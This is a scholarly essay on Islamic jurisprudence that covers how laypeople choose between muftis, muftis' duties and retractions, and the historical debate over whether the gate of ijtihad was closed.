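She has already asked the market mufti, who wrote that her marriage is valid. She takes the sheet to the old jurist, who writes underneath that the marriage is invalid and doesn't comment on the first answer. Al-Nawawi tells muftis to do this when a qualified colleague disagrees with them on a question open to ijtihad, so the old jurist's silence suggests that he accepts the market mufti as a colleague. If he had struck out the answer, she would have learned that he considered the market mufti unqualified or plainly wrong. If he had written that he agreed, she would have been bound by the ruling, according to Ibn al-Salah.

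Shafi'is gave five kinds of advice to a layperson with two conflicting fatwas: take the stricter, take the more lenient, follow the more learned and scrupulous mufti, ask a third mufti and act on the answer he supports, or choose freely. Ibn al-Salah combined several of these. She should follow the better mufti if she can identify him, and otherwise ask a third. If that is impossible and the question is whether something is forbidden, she should treat it as forbidden unless she has already acted. She may choose freely only if everything is equal. Al-Nawawi preferred free choice, because a layperson's only duty is to follow a qualified scholar. He thought laypeople should not have to do more, because the signs that one fatwa is better than another are too hard to perceive and the differences between mujtahids are too small. A layperson who may choose freely in one case still may not make a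 habit of picking the easiest answer. Al-Shithri reports that scholars unanimously forbid this, since no single scholar accepts all the concessions such a person would collect.

The outcome for the woman depends on which jurist's rule she uses to choose between the muftis. Ibn al-Salah would tell her that the old man's answer binds her and that she is not married. Al-Nawawi's preferred rule would let her accept the market mufti's answer and stay with her husband.

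### Does the vouching ever stop?

She trusted the old jurist because a former student vouched for him. By Ibn al-Salah's standard, the student's word counts only if he can recognise real expertise. She can ask someone else whether the student can do this, but then she needs to know whether that person is a good judge of students. Malik's seventy witnesses raise the same difficulty, as does the ruler's vetting, because the ruler relies on scholars whom somebody must first identify as trustworthy. If each person who vouches needs an expert to vouch for him, she can never finish checking.

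The regress is infinite only if recognising expertise takes as much learning as having it. In his autobiography, *Deliverance from Error*, al-Ghazali argues that it takes less. Someone who learns a little law and medicine and reads the experts' books can know for himself, without taqlid, that al-Shafi'i was a jurist and Galen a doctor. A layperson who has studied a little law can therefore recognise a jurist without needing another expert to confirm his judgment.

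Al-Ghazali's examples concern whether a man is a jurist at all. Ranking two jurists is harder because it requires comparing how they handle difficult cases. So the student is more reliable when he says both men are qualified than when he says the old man is better. This supports the Shafi'is who did not require laypeople to find the most learned mufti.

The woman still has to decide whether to believe the student, but she needs no legal training to investigate whether he is honest and whether he really studied law. His neighbours saw him leave for the college every day for ten years, and the merchants know whether he pays his debts. The Humble I says that a layperson may act on a strong probability, rather than certainty, that a man is qualified. Her chain of trust can therefore be quite short, and it ends in things that ordinary people have seen.

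A short chain can still mislead her if the people in it share a mistake. Seventy witnesses who all studied under one teacher may provide little more evidence than one. If unqualified men have taken over a town's posts, as Ibn al-Salah said could happen, they will train students who sincerely recommend them, and she will see the same signs of learning as in a well-run town. Yusuf points to the Muslim community's testimony that the four founders were qualified. That testimony comes from many lands and centuries, so a local fraud could not have produced it, but it doesn't show whether the man near the market understands the founder he claims to follow. A better test is to ask scholars elsewhere who did not train with the local muftis and owe them nothing. The jurists of Tangier could write to Ibn Rushd in Cordoba when they wanted an outside opinion, but few laypeople could do the same.

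## The thirteenth century: what a mufti owes the questioner, and what happens when a ruling changes

A layperson can choose her mufti carefully and still be unable to check what he tells her. The manuals therefore impose duties on the mufti towards her, some for when he answers and others for when he later changes his mind. Al-Nawawi sets out most of them in *The Etiquettes of a Fatwā*.

### "I don't know"

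Al-Haytham ibn Jamil said he saw people ask Malik forty-eight questions, and that Malik answered "I don't know" to thirty-two. Al-Ghazali gave slightly different figures, but in both versions Malik declines to answer most of them. When someone protested that a question was easy, Malik grew angry and said that nothing in knowledge is light. Çinar (2020), in *Ibn al-Salah's Evaluations on Some Basic Issues of Fatwa Method*, retells a similar story about al-Qasim ibn Muhammad, one of the seven leading jurists of early Medina. A man insisted that people had sent him to al-Qasim and that he knew nobody else to ask. Al-Qasim said he did not know the answer, and told the man not to let the long beard and the crowd deceive him.

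Ibn Abi Layla recalled 120 Companions from Medina who passed each question along until it came back to the first man. If every scholar did this, laypeople would get no rulings. Al-Nawawi admires the Companions' caution, but he also makes giving fatwas a collective duty of the qualified jurists in a place. If only one lives there, he must answer, unless the question is about something that has not happened. A mufti who cannot work out the answer may not guess, and should send the questioner to a colleague or wait until he can.

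A mufti also should not answer when he is angry, hungry, thirsty, sleepy, exhausted, grieving, overjoyed, ill, too hot or in need of a toilet. If he answers anyway and believes he got it right, al-Nawawi accepts the fatwa but thinks the mufti took a risk. This is generous, since an angry man is a poor judge of whether anger affected his answer.

Al-Nawawi prefers muftis to work unpaid but allows them a stipend from the treasury. The caliph 'Umar reportedly gave each mufti a hundred dinars a year. A mufti with a stipend may not charge fees, and Ibn al-Salah forbids him to accept gifts from people who hope to buy a particular answer. Al-Qazwini, another Shafi'i, got around the ban on fees by reasoning that a mufti owes people only a spoken answer, so he may charge for writing it down.

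### Getting the facts and giving a usable answer

*The Stumbling of Fatwa and Its Impact On Islamic Societies* (Bensala, 2023) cites an example from the Hanbali jurist Ibn 'Aqil. Someone asks whether he may eat after dawn in Ramadan. The mufti has to ask which dawn the questioner means, because the fast begins at the true dawn, not at the faint light that appears before it.

Al-Nawawi tells muftis to read the whole question sheet, and the end most carefully, since a single word there can change the question. If a word is ambiguous, the mufti should ask about it. If he knows something about the case that is not on the sheet, he should not quietly build it into his answer. He should either answer the question as written or write, "if the case is such-and-such, the answer is such-and-such."

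A mufti could also list every possible version of the facts with a ruling for each. A Maliki jurist named Abu al-Hasan disliked this because it teaches dishonest people which version to claim. Al-Nawawi therefore prefers that the mufti question the person directly, and set out the versions in detail if he can't find the person. He also advises muftis to draw a line through any blank space on the sheet, because someone once ruined a fatwa by the judge Abu Hamid al-Marwarrudhi by adding words in a gap.

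The answers to some questions depend on how people in a particular town speak. Suppose a man swears never to eat meat again and then eats fish. Whether he has broken his oath depends on what his neighbours mean by "meat". Al-Nawawi forbids a mufti from elsewhere to answer questions about oaths or admissions of debt unless he knows the local usage as well as the townspeople do. Al-Qarafi, whom Bensala quotes, held more generally that a ruling based on custom differs between countries with different customs and changes when the custom changes. If the custom has changed, a mufti can correctly give opposite answers to the same question twenty years apart.

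The questioner also needs an answer she can act on. Al-Nawawi says that "there is a difference of opinion on this" is not an answer, and that the mufti should give the opinion he prefers, in words a layperson understands. In an inheritance case, he should divide the estate into shares and say how many each person receives, rather than quote the Qur'an's words that a male gets the share of two females. Abu Hamid once received a long question that ended "Is it permissible or not?" and wrote back, "No, and with Allah is every success." The questioner can easily follow such an answer, but she doesn't learn from it whether another competent mufti would have answered differently.

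The mufti must not favour her by writing down what helps her case and leaving out what hurts it. But he may show her a lawful way out of a difficulty. A man told Abu Hanifa that he had sworn to have intercourse with his wife during the day in Ramadan without sinning or having to atone. Abu Hanifa told him to take her on a journey, since travellers need not fast.

### Leaving out the proof and overstating the ruling

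Al-Saymari advised muftis to give the proof when a jurist asks and omit it when a layperson does. For example, if a fellow jurist asked about marriage without a guardian, he would quote the Prophet's words. His pupil al-Mawardi left out proofs altogether, reasoning that a mufti who starts explaining soon becomes a teacher. Al-Nawawi partly disagreed with both and saw no harm in quoting a short, clear text.

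The layperson should not ask "Why do you say this?" If hearing the proof would put her mind at rest, she may ask for it at another meeting, or at the same one after she has accepted the answer. Al-Sam'ani (d. 1096), who was less strict, let her ask and required the mufti to reply if the proof was decisive. If it was only probable, the mufti could decline, because explaining it would involve reasoning she could not follow. Bensala, writing for modern muftis, wants them to explain their evidence every time, arguing that people obey more readily when they understand.

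Al-Saymari's advice follows from the view that a layperson cannot weigh a proof against its rivals. But under al-Sam'ani's rule, a mufti who has a decisive proof must produce it, so if he declines, she learns that the question is open to ijtihad. She then knows that other muftis may differ and that this one may change his mind. She would learn the same thing if muftis followed Bensala's advice to say "this is God's rule" only when the proof is decisive. Al-Nawawi allows strong language more freely, letting a mufti write that all Muslims agree, or that anyone who disagrees has sinned, if the situation calls for it.

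Al-Saymari also let a mufti deter a layperson by giving a harsher answer than the mufti himself believes, provided the words can bear another meaning. His precedent was Ibn 'Abbas, a Companion, who told one man that a murderer cannot repent and told another that he can. Ibn 'Abbas explained that he had seen in the first man's eyes an intent to kill, while the second had already killed and came in remorse. Al-Saymari applied this to a man who asks whether he would be executed for killing his slave. The mufti may quote a report in which the Prophet says, "We will kill whoever kills his slave," even if he does not think the law requires execution, because "kill" has more than one sense.

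The mufti has to guess the man's intentions from his face. Few people would object if he misled a would-be murderer, but if he guesses wrong he may drive a remorseful man to despair. The practice also makes stern fatwas less informative to everyone else, since a layperson cannot tell whether her mufti is stating the law or trying to frighten her. Al-Nawawi reports the rule without objecting to it, though it is hard to reconcile with his own demand for a clear answer. Al-Saymari may have limited the rule further in his lost manual.

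### When the mufti changes his mind

Even the most respected authorities reversed their rulings. 'Umar set the compensation for a severed thumb at fifteen camels and for a little finger at six, because a thumb is more useful. He then learned that the Prophet had set ten for every finger, and adopted that figure. Al Hussein, in *The position of the fatwa on the mufti’s reversal of his fatwa*, collects this and other cases and asks what a layperson should do when her mufti reverses a ruling.

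Al-Nawawi's rules depend on how far she has acted and on why the mufti changed his mind:

| The questioner's situation | The question was open to ijtihad | The old ruling broke decisive proof |
|---|---|---|
| She has not acted on the ruling | She may no longer act on it | She may no longer act on it |
| She has completed the act, such as a prayer | The act stands | The act is void |
| She married on the ruling and is still married | She must separate | She must separate |
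| She has not heard of the change | Her position stays as it was | The mufti must tell her, even if she has already acted |

Completed acts stand because of a maxim that one ijtihad does not cancel another. The mufti's old and new views are both probable, and he may change his mind again. If each opinion could undo what people did under the last, nobody could be sure that a prayer or a sale was finished. For the same reason, a judge's verdict on a debatable question survives a later change of opinion, even his own. The maxim does not apply when decisive proof rules out the old view. A fallibilist can accept the maxim without calling the old ruling true, since he holds that God excuses honest mistakes.

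The standard precedent for undoing an act is a fatwa by Ibn Mas'ud in Kufa. He told a man he could marry the mother of a wife he had divorced before consummation. On a visit to Medina, Ibn Mas'ud learned that he was wrong. The Qur'an (4:23) forbids a man to marry his wife's mother and mentions consummation only as a condition for the ban on her daughters. Ibn Mas'ud went back to Kufa, looked for the man and separated the couple. Al Hussein treats the verse as explicit, but one of the most learned Companions had misread it, so a proof that jurists call decisive may become obvious only after someone points it out.

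### Does a marriage count as finished?

Al-Nawawi writes that he knows of no disagreement with these rules, but Al Hussein shows that jurists did disagree about marriage. In one of their test cases, a couple follows a mufti's ruling and marries without a guardian, and the mufti later decides that such marriages are invalid. Many theorists required the couple to separate. Fakhr al-Din al-Razi (d. 1210) compared them to people praying behind a leader who realises midway that he is facing the wrong direction, and who turn when he turns. On this view, the maxim covers what the couple have already done but doesn't allow them to stay together.

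Other jurists let the marriage continue. Al Hussein cites several Hanbalis, including Ibn Qudama (d. 1223), who treated acting on a fatwa like receiving a judge's verdict, which a later opinion cannot overturn. Al Hussein agrees, and replies to al-Razi that worshippers have to follow their leader until the prayer ends, whereas a layperson could have asked a different mufti from the start. He adds that if marriages ended whenever a mufti changed his mind, laypeople would have to keep track of every mufti they had consulted.

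The Hanbali position is more persuasive. The mufti's second opinion is no more certain than his first, and the couple did what the law asked of them. If he had died the day after the wedding, the marriage would have lasted. Al-Nawawi's rule also fits poorly with his view that a layperson may choose freely when muftis disagree, since the wife could presumably find another mufti who still considers her married. In al-Razi's favour, she had no reason to think the marriage valid except her mufti's word, and he has now withdrawn it. A couple could avoid the problem by getting a judge to uphold the marriage. Al Hussein reports agreement that the verdict then stands whatever the mufti thinks, unless it contradicts decisive proof.

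Ibn al-Salah added a rule for muftis who answer according to a school. If a Shafi'i mufti discovers that his answer contradicted al-Shafi'i's own text, the questioner must undo what she did, even on a question open to ijtihad, because that text has the same authority for the mufti as revelation has for an independent jurist. Ibn al-Qayyim objected that neither God nor the Prophet gave any jurist's words such authority. If a founder's words had it, he argued, a mufti who disagreed with him would be a sinner, and nobody believed that. The objection is strong, since under Ibn al-Salah's rule a couple might have to separate because their mufti had misremembered al-Shafi'i's text.

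Ibn al-Qayyim also questioned whether someone who hasn't yet acted must drop the old ruling at once. He would have her wait and ask another mufti, and follow the old ruling if that mufti supports it. If there is no other mufti in town, she should ask the first one why he changed his mind. She may still use the old ruling if he merely prefers another view or has found that he departed from his school, but not if he has found a decisive text against it. This is more work for her, but it helps her tell whether he changed his preference or discovered an error.

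### Telling the questioner, and asking again

A retraction helps the questioner only if she hears about it. Al-Nawawi says that the mufti must tell her before she acts, and afterwards too if she has something to undo. Al-Razi says only that telling her is better, because she relied on the mufti's word and would be acting on something he no longer believes. Until she finds out, nobody blames her for following the old ruling. Ibn Mas'ud could go back to Kufa and look for one man, but a mufti who had answered hundreds of travellers could not have traced them all. Al Hussein suggests that muftis today announce their retractions on social media or their own websites.

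When the same question comes up a second time, a mufti who remembers his earlier answer and its proof may repeat it. Otherwise he should examine the question again. Jurists compared him to a traveller without water, who on one view must search for it again before each prayer for which he purifies himself with earth instead.

Al-Nawawi's manual is less clear on whether the layperson must ask again, because it contains both answers. In the part on muftis, he quotes the judge Abu al-Tayyib, who says that she must, unless the matter comes up so often that asking every time would be a burden. In the part on questioners, he prefers the view that she need not, since she knows the ruling and may presume that the mufti still holds it. The second answer fits better with the mufti's duty to notify her of any change, because his silence then gives her some reason to think there has been none.

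Ibn al-Sabbagh thought the problem arose only with a living mufti's own opinions, because a dead founder cannot change his mind. Al-Nawawi rejected the distinction because a living mufti who reports the founder's views may later decide that he misunderstood them.

### Who pays for a wrong fatwa?

Suppose a mufti tells a merchant that his oil is impure and he must pour it away. The merchant does so, then learns that a decisive text makes the oil lawful. According to al-Isfarayini, a qualified mufti must compensate the merchant, but an unqualified one owes him nothing. A merchant who relied on an unqualified mufti had not met his own legal duty to choose a qualified one.

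Ibn al-Salah reported this view without comment, but al-Nawawi found it problematic. He suggested applying the existing Shafi'i rules on who bears the loss when one person deceives another over stolen property or a marriage. Or, he thought, jurists could say firmly that the mufti owes nothing, because a fatwa does not compel anyone to act.

This last argument works best in a city with many muftis. Al-Khatib al-Baghdadi held that a layperson in a town with only one mufti must accept that mufti's fatwa, so the merchant there had little choice about the oil. But if qualified muftis had to pay for their errors, they would have another reason to say "I don't know". Al-Isfarayini limited that risk by requiring a mufti to pay only when his fatwa contradicted decisive proof, so the questioner bears the loss on any question open to ijtihad.

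### "Consult your heart"

The mufti may also misjudge the case even when he is right about the law, and sometimes only the questioner can notice. When Wabisa ibn Ma'bad asked the Prophet about righteousness and sin, the Prophet tapped him on the chest and told him three times to ask his heart. He said that sin is what unsettles the soul, "even if people give you fatwas".

Taken alone, the report would let anyone overrule any mufti. In Yaqeen Institute's *Follow Your Heart or Trust the Scholars?* (2026), Ovamir Anjum points to a longer version in which the Prophet also forbids the meat of domestic donkeys and of beasts with canine teeth, so a Muslim whose heart is at ease with donkey meat still may not eat it. Anjum also warns that what feels like conscience may be habit, desire or the opinion of one's friends. But jurists did not dismiss the report. In *Consult Your Heart* (2021), Al-Khatib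 argues that the legal tradition concentrated on outward acts and the ijtihad of jurists but left room for the inner moral judgment of ordinary people.

Al-Sam'ani thought the best view was that a fatwa binds the questioner once she feels that it is sound. Ibn al-Salah replied that he had found this view in no other author. Under Ibn al-Salah's rule, if her town has only one mufti, she must follow that mufti's answer however she feels about it. If there are others, and she has no reason to think the first one better, she may act on her unease by asking another, but she may not replace the ruling with one of her own.

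Her position is stronger when she knows a fact the mufti did not. The Prophet said that he was only human and judged disputes by what he heard, so a litigant might win by speaking better than his opponent. A winner who knows the property belongs to the other man must not take it, because he would be taking a piece of hellfire. Anjum's essay for Yaqeen Institute extends this to fatwas, which also rest on assumptions about the facts. The extension is his own, but it fits al-Nawawi's rule that a mufti answers the question on the sheet. If the sheet misstates the facts, a correct fatwa may not apply to the person who asked.

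A vague worry does not have the same force. When a man suspected that he had broken his ritual purity during prayer, the Prophet told him to continue unless he heard a sound or noticed a smell. Jurists drew from this the maxim that doubt does not remove certainty. The woman who married without her guardian need not leave her husband just because the fatwa makes her uneasy. But if she wrote to the mufti that her husband was a suitable match and now knows that he lied about his family and his trade, then on the stricter Hanafi view the mufti has not yet ruled on her marriage, and she must go back and tell the mufti about the lie.

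## The eleventh century to the present: could qualified jurists die out, and was the gate of ijtihad closed?

All these rules assume that the woman has a mufti to go back to. Al-Juwayni (d. 1085), al-Ghazali's teacher, asked in *al-Ghiyathi* what people would owe God if there were no muftis left. He dedicated the book to Nizam al-Mulk, the vizier who governed the Seljuk Empire. Most of it is about rulers, but *The Endangered Sharīʿa* (Anjum, 2024) notes that al-Juwayni called the short last section, on the loss of the jurists, his main objective. *Jurisprudence of Mappo al-Juwaini on Extinction of Shari'a* (Nakata, 1996) observes that he treated the question as a legal problem, not as a prophecy about the end of the world.

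### Al-Juwayni's four stages

In a passage that appears in English in Oasis' *The Erosion of Sharia*, al-Juwayni imagines legal knowledge disappearing in four stages. Ordinary people have less to follow at each one:

1. Mujtahids are still alive, and laypeople follow them. If there is no ruler, people take public affairs to the scholars as well. Each region follows its most learned scholar, and equals who cannot agree on which of them should lead draw lots.
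2. The mujtahids have died out, but reliable scholars still transmit the doctrines of the schools. Laypeople follow those doctrines.
3. The transmitters have gone too, and people remember only the outlines of the law. They manage with a simple primer, which al-Juwayni supplies.
4. Even the outlines are lost. People must believe in God and the Prophet, if they still know of them, but the law no longer binds them.

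The woman who married without her guardian could get a fresh ruling at the first stage and her school's ruling at the second. At the third stage, she would presumably know that marriage is lawful and adultery is not, but nobody could tell her whether she had needed a guardian. At the fourth stage, no rule about marriage would bind her.

Al-Juwayni did not think people at the second stage were badly off. He ranked a developed school above even the separate opinions of Abu Bakr and 'Umar, because the Companions had not organised their rulings under general principles.

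Al-Juwayni's account of the fourth stage depends on his theology. As an Ash'ari, he held that people cannot discover through reason what God permits or forbids. He imagines islanders who have heard that God is one and that He sent a prophet, but who have never met a scholar. They can use reason to avoid things that kill, but it cannot place them under a religious duty. Anjum contrasts them with the hero of a philosophical tale that Ibn Tufayl wrote in Spain a century later. That boy grows up alone on an island and works out the truths of metaphysics and morality for himself. The Mu'tazili al-Ka'bi (d. 931) had argued that the law could never disappear, because God must do what is best for people.

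Some of al-Juwayni's fellow Ash'aris also thought the fourth stage impossible, since God promises in the Qur'an (15:9) to preserve what He has revealed. Al-Juwayni replied that the verse protects the text of the Qur'an, and a text can survive without anyone who knows how to derive law from it. He also cited a report in which the Prophet foresees two men arguing over a rule and finding nobody who knows the answer. Elsewhere in the book he refuses to treat a report from only a few transmitters as certain, so he could hardly claim certainty for this one. But he only needed to show that this stage was possible, and he thought it unlikely in the short term.

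Al-Juwayni was less sure about the earlier stages. He wrote that an age with transmitters but no mujtahids "almost fits" his own. Anjum takes this as a hint that al-Juwayni might be the last mujtahid. Hallaq, in *Was the Gate of Ijtihad Closed?*, stresses the "almost" and points out that al-Juwayni was himself a distinguished mujtahid.

Hallaq and Anjum also disagree about what keeps jurists in existence. Hallaq reads al-Juwayni as putting the scholars in charge when the ruler cannot perform ijtihad. Anjum objects that more than three-fifths of al-Juwayni's book is about establishing a legitimate ruler, and that legal knowledge starts to disappear in it only after political order has collapsed. The order of the book supports Anjum's reading. Scholars may be able to guide people for a time without a ruler, but al-Juwayni seems to have doubted that they could keep training successors.

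### Can an age lack a mujtahid?

Hanbalis said that qualified jurists (mujtahids) could not die out. The earliest version of their case that Hallaq found is in a notebook by Ibn 'Aqil (d. 1119), who records an argument with a Hanafi in Baghdad. "Where are the mujtahids?" the Hanafi asked, adding that this "closes the gate of judgeship", because many jurists required a judge to be a mujtahid.

Ibn 'Aqil gave two replies. First, the Hanafi held that a mujtahid had to certify the rulings of a judge who was not one, so his position required at least one mujtahid. Second, consensus is the agreement of mujtahids, so if there were none, God would have taken away one of the sources of the law.

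Both replies show that a world without mujtahids would be inconvenient, but not that it is impossible. The Hanafi could drop the demand for certification, as later jurists did when they accepted judges who only applied their school's rulings. Existing consensus would still bind people, even if nobody could add to it.

A century later al-Amidi set out a fuller Hanbali case in order to refute it. The Hanbalis cited three reports in which the Prophet promises that knowledge and sound judgment will stay with his community until the Day of Judgment. They also argued that ijtihad is a collective duty, so the whole community is at fault if nobody performs it. Since the community as a whole cannot fall into error, they concluded, somebody must always be performing ijtihad.

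Al-Amidi answered the three reports with five others that predict the loss of knowledge. He answered the argument from duty by saying that ijtihad is not a collective duty as long as people can rely on rulings passed down from earlier jurists. Al-Taftazani (d. 1390) added that the duty binds people only while some of them are capable of it, so nobody sins by leaving it undone if all the qualified scholars have died.

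Al-Taftazani's reply excuses the generation that has no mujtahids, but not the one before it, which could have trained some and did not. A Hanbali could say that this earlier generation agreed on an error. Al-Amidi's reply works only for questions that earlier jurists answered. Ibn 'Abd al-Salam, a thirteenth-century Shafi'i, rejected all talk of a closed gate because a new case may come up that the texts do not settle.

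The two sides often used "mujtahid" for different ranks of jurist. Al-Rafi'i (d. 1226) wrote that Muslims "seem to agree" that there were no mujtahids in his day. This astonished al-Zarkashi, a later Shafi'i, who knew that the Hanbalis and some Shafi'is disagreed. Hallaq thinks al-Rafi'i meant men who could found a school, because al-Rafi'i's own pupil considered him a mujtahid of a lower rank. When Ibn 'Abd al-Salam claimed ijtihad, the sultan told him to prove it so that he could become the head of a fifth school, although he had not claimed that rank.

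Al-Ansari (d. 1707) and his commentator separated the two claims. They wrote that if "mujtahid" means someone of Abu Hanifa's stature, none are left, but lesser mujtahids may well exist. Most of the parties could have accepted this. The Hanbalis would still have had to show that God guarantees at least one lesser mujtahid. Their best evidence was the three reports, which al-Amidi could counter with other reports.

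### Al-Suyuti claims the rank

In Cairo in the late fifteenth century, al-Suyuti (1445–1505), a Shafi'i, announced that he was qualified to perform ijtihad, and that God had given the duty of performing it in that age to him alone. He defended the claim in a book and used its title to accuse his opponents of not knowing that ijtihad is a duty in every age. Like the Hanbalis, he argued that a community without mujtahids would have agreed on an error.

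Al-Suyuti also wanted to be the renewer of the tenth Islamic century, which was about to begin. According to a well-known report, God sends someone at the turn of each century to renew the religion, and jurists expected this renewer to be a mujtahid.

Many of his colleagues denied that he had any right to ijtihad, and his terminology made the dispute worse. He called himself a *mutlaq* ("absolute") mujtahid, meaning the highest rank within the Shafi'i school, and reserved *mustaqill* ("independent") for founders such as al-Shafi'i. But many scholars used *mutlaq* for the founders, so they thought he was claiming to be al-Shafi'i's equal.

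Hallaq blames much of the hostility on the character of al-Suyuti, who praised himself and called his critics fools. That is plausible, because earlier jurists had claimed ijtihad within their schools without an outcry, and most later authors recognised al-Suyuti as the renewer. But his vanity does not explain all of the hostility. Hallaq also writes that support for taqlid had been growing steadily among jurists, and that far fewer of them claimed ijtihad after al-Suyuti's death.

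### Schacht's closed door and Hallaq's reply

In the twentieth century, Western historians took over the question, and Joseph Schacht gave the standard account in *An Introduction to Islamic Law* (1964). He wrote that by about 900, jurists in every school believed they had fully debated and permanently settled the important questions. In his account, a consensus gradually formed that nobody was still qualified to reason independently, and that jurists could only explain, apply and at most interpret existing doctrine. But he thought later jurists were as creative as their predecessors within these limits, because new facts kept arising.

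Other historians dropped the qualification. Noel Coulson wrote that jurists had recognised that their creative force was spent. Kesgin (2011), in *A Critical Analysis of the Schacht's Argument and Contemporary Debates*, surveys these positions and notes that H. A. R. Gibb instead attributed the closure to scholars' fear of individual reinterpretation. Historians also disagreed about the date, and some put the closure as late as the thirteenth century.

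Hallaq attacked the whole account in 1984. His argument has five steps:

1. Legal theory required ijtihad. Theorists called it a collective duty and set qualifications that a good jurist could meet.
2. Sunnis gradually excluded the groups that rejected analogy, the main tool of ijtihad. The Zahiris are his chief example.
3. Jurists went on performing ijtihad after 900. Al-Tabari (d. 923) founded a school of his own. Al-Istakhri (d. 939), a Shafi'i, reached rulings that no existing school held. When people complained that al-Dariki, another Shafi'i, had contradicted both Abu Hanifa and al-Shafi'i, he recited a report from the Prophet and said it was better to follow that.
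4. Nobody in the first five Islamic centuries mentioned a closed gate of ijtihad. Hallaq searched works by eight leading theorists of the eleventh century without finding the phrase, and dates the controversy to about 1100 or soon afterwards.
5. Jurists never reached a consensus on closure, since the Hanbalis and prominent Shafi'is opposed it. Even those who thought that mujtahids had died out usually wrote that people "seem to agree", which is not how jurists reported a real consensus.

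Al-Shawkani, the Yemeni critic of taqlid, had strengthened the fifth step by arguing that only mujtahids can form a consensus, so there could never have been a consensus that no mujtahids existed.

The third and fifth steps weaken Schacht's argument the most. If jurists were openly overruling al-Shafi'i in the 930s, there was no general bar on independent reasoning by 900. Al-Zarkashi's surprise at al-Rafi'i shows that jurists still disagreed in the fourteenth century.

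The fourth step is weaker than Hallaq suggests. He says that eleventh-century jurists did not discuss the extinction of mujtahids, but a few pages earlier he quotes al-Juwayni discussing it at length. More than a century before al-Juwayni, al-Ka'bi denied that the law could disappear. So jurists had this worry early, even if the phrase about the gate came later. The exchange from Ibn 'Aqil's notebook is about the closing of the gate of judgeship.

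Hallaq also argues that scholars named a renewer for every century, and that each renewer had to be a mujtahid. This shows that the scholars who chose the renewers believed mujtahids still existed. But most of those scholars were Shafi'is, and Hallaq admits that Hanafis and Malikis, who were readier to accept that mujtahids had died out, took no part.

Kesgin places the historians W. Montgomery Watt and Bernard Weiss between the two camps. Watt had doubted parts of the standard account ten years before Hallaq's article, though Hallaq thought Watt had offered nothing to replace it.

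### Why jurists might have wanted limits

Many jurists denied that anyone could perform ijtihad, which is odd if it remained a duty. One explanation is that courts needed predictable judges. In the eighth century Ibn al-Muqaffa', an official under the early Abbasid caliphs, complained that the law might permit an execution or a marriage in al-Hira and forbid it in nearby Kufa. He urged the caliph to choose among the conflicting rulings and issue a single code.

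The caliph did not do so. Vogel suggests in the 1992 conference paper *The Closing of the Door of Ijtihad* that the jurists later limited themselves so that rulers would not do it for them. Under the strict theory, a judge had to reason afresh in each case, and neither precedent nor the ruler could bind him. Suppose that the woman's father goes to court to have her marriage declared invalid. Such a judge might rule for him on Monday and against another father with the same case on Tuesday, and the second father would suspect a bribe. Al-Mawardi reports that some jurists therefore forbade a Shafi'i judge to rule by Hanafi doctrine. He conceded that good policy required this, but denied that the law did.

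Vogel thinks the doctrine of closure was meant for ordinary judges and muftis, and that a jurist with enough courage and prestige could still ignore it. This would explain why jurists said there were no mujtahids while praising particular colleagues as mujtahids. The explanation fits the evidence, but Vogel offers it as a hypothesis, and he quotes no jurist who gives keeping rulers out of the law as his reason for denying that mujtahids existed.

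Mohammad Fadel reached a similar view of taqlid from Maliki law. His article *The Social Logic of Taqlid and the Rise of the Mukhtasar* (1996) is about the mukhtasar, a short handbook that states the school's rule on each point. A judge who must apply the handbook has less discretion, and a merchant can find out the rule before he signs a contract. In Fadel's view, taqlid gave the law stability while letting jurists adapt it in a controlled way. However, a judge who must follow the handbook also has to repeat its mistakes.

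Sherman Jackson, who studied the Maliki jurist al-Qarafi, explained how law could change under taqlid. A jurist could keep the ruling of his school's founder but change which cases it covered, for example by arguing that a rule stated in general terms was meant only for certain cases. Jackson called this "legal scaffolding". He concluded that taqlid was "primarily about authority, not content", because jurists credited new ideas to a founder whose authority would get those ideas accepted.

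Ibrahim, in *Rethinking the Taqlīd Hegemony*, places the move to taqlid in the eleventh to thirteenth centuries. He argues that jurists of that period reworked the founders' views, ranked muftis and judges in new ways, and justified the change by saying that mujtahids had died out. On this account, the claim partly served to build a more stable legal system, though jurists who found it useful could also have believed it.

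In the twentieth century the Turkish scholar Said Nursi (d. 1960) argued for keeping the gate of ijtihad closed for another reason. He accepted ijtihad in principle but compared the Muslims of his day to people in a hut during a winter storm, who block even small holes.

### The same work under another name

Much of the disagreement between historians comes from how they define "ijtihad". Hallaq counts a jurist's departure from his school's founder as ijtihad, while Jackson would call much of the same activity taqlid. Medieval usage varied too. El Shamsy, in *Rethinking taqlid in the early Shafi'i school*, found that when a jurist accepted al-Shafi'i's view because he found the proof convincing, Shafi'is before the thirteenth century called this ittiba' rather than taqlid. *Rethinking the Taqlīd–Ijtihād Dichotomy* (2016) also describes jurists who recognised a third category besides ijtihad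 and taqlid.

*Rethinking the Concepts of Ijtihād and Taqlīd in the Ḥanafī Tradition* (Sarıtaş 2025) shows how much the use of "mujtahid" and "muqallid" changed within the Hanafi school. From the tenth to the thirteenth century, Hanafis used "muqallid" only for people without legal training. They called a jurist an absolute mujtahid if he could weigh opinions across the whole law and choose among them on legal grounds, even if he belonged to a school. In the eleventh century, al-Sarakhsi said a man could reach ijtihad by memorising al-Shaybani's main law book and the views of the early jurists. Al-Samarqandi (d. 1144), like al-Ghazali, wrote that jurists in practice developed the ability by studying existing rulings.

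By the sixteenth century, Hanafis were calling a jurist with the same skills a muqallid. Sarıtaş concludes that jurists had changed how they described their work, not how they did it. Jurists went on producing original opinions and departing from the founders of their schools after the sixteenth century. If that was ijtihad, Sarıtaş argues, Hallaq cannot explain why almost everyone by then agreed that there were no mujtahids.

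Some of Hallaq's own evidence supports Sarıtaş. In the sixteenth century, Ottoman jurists argued over charitable endowments of cash, which lent money at a profit and so looked like usury. The chief mufti, Abu al-Sa'ud, defended them with an opinion of Zufar, a pupil of Abu Hanifa, that the school had long set aside. He supported it by analogy, and his opponents answered with their own analogies. Jurists argued in the same way about tobacco and coffee. None of these jurists had a reputation as a mujtahid. The Egyptian historian al-Jabarti, writing around 1800, did not call his father a mujtahid, even though he said that his father had given up taqlid, derived rulings and written on the legality of newly invented instruments.

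Al-Marakeby (2024), in *Is Independent Legal Reasoning Incompatible with Following Earlier Jurists?*, objects to Jackson's suggestion that the Ottoman jurists were not really practising taqlid, and gives more weight to their own account of what they were doing. He relies on al-Shatibi's fourteenth-century distinction between ijtihad that derives a rule from the texts and ijtihad that decides whether a rule covers the case at hand. Al-Shatibi thought that the first kind might cease, but that the second would last until the Day of Judgment, because no two cases are exactly alike and a rule that nobody can apply exists only in the mind.

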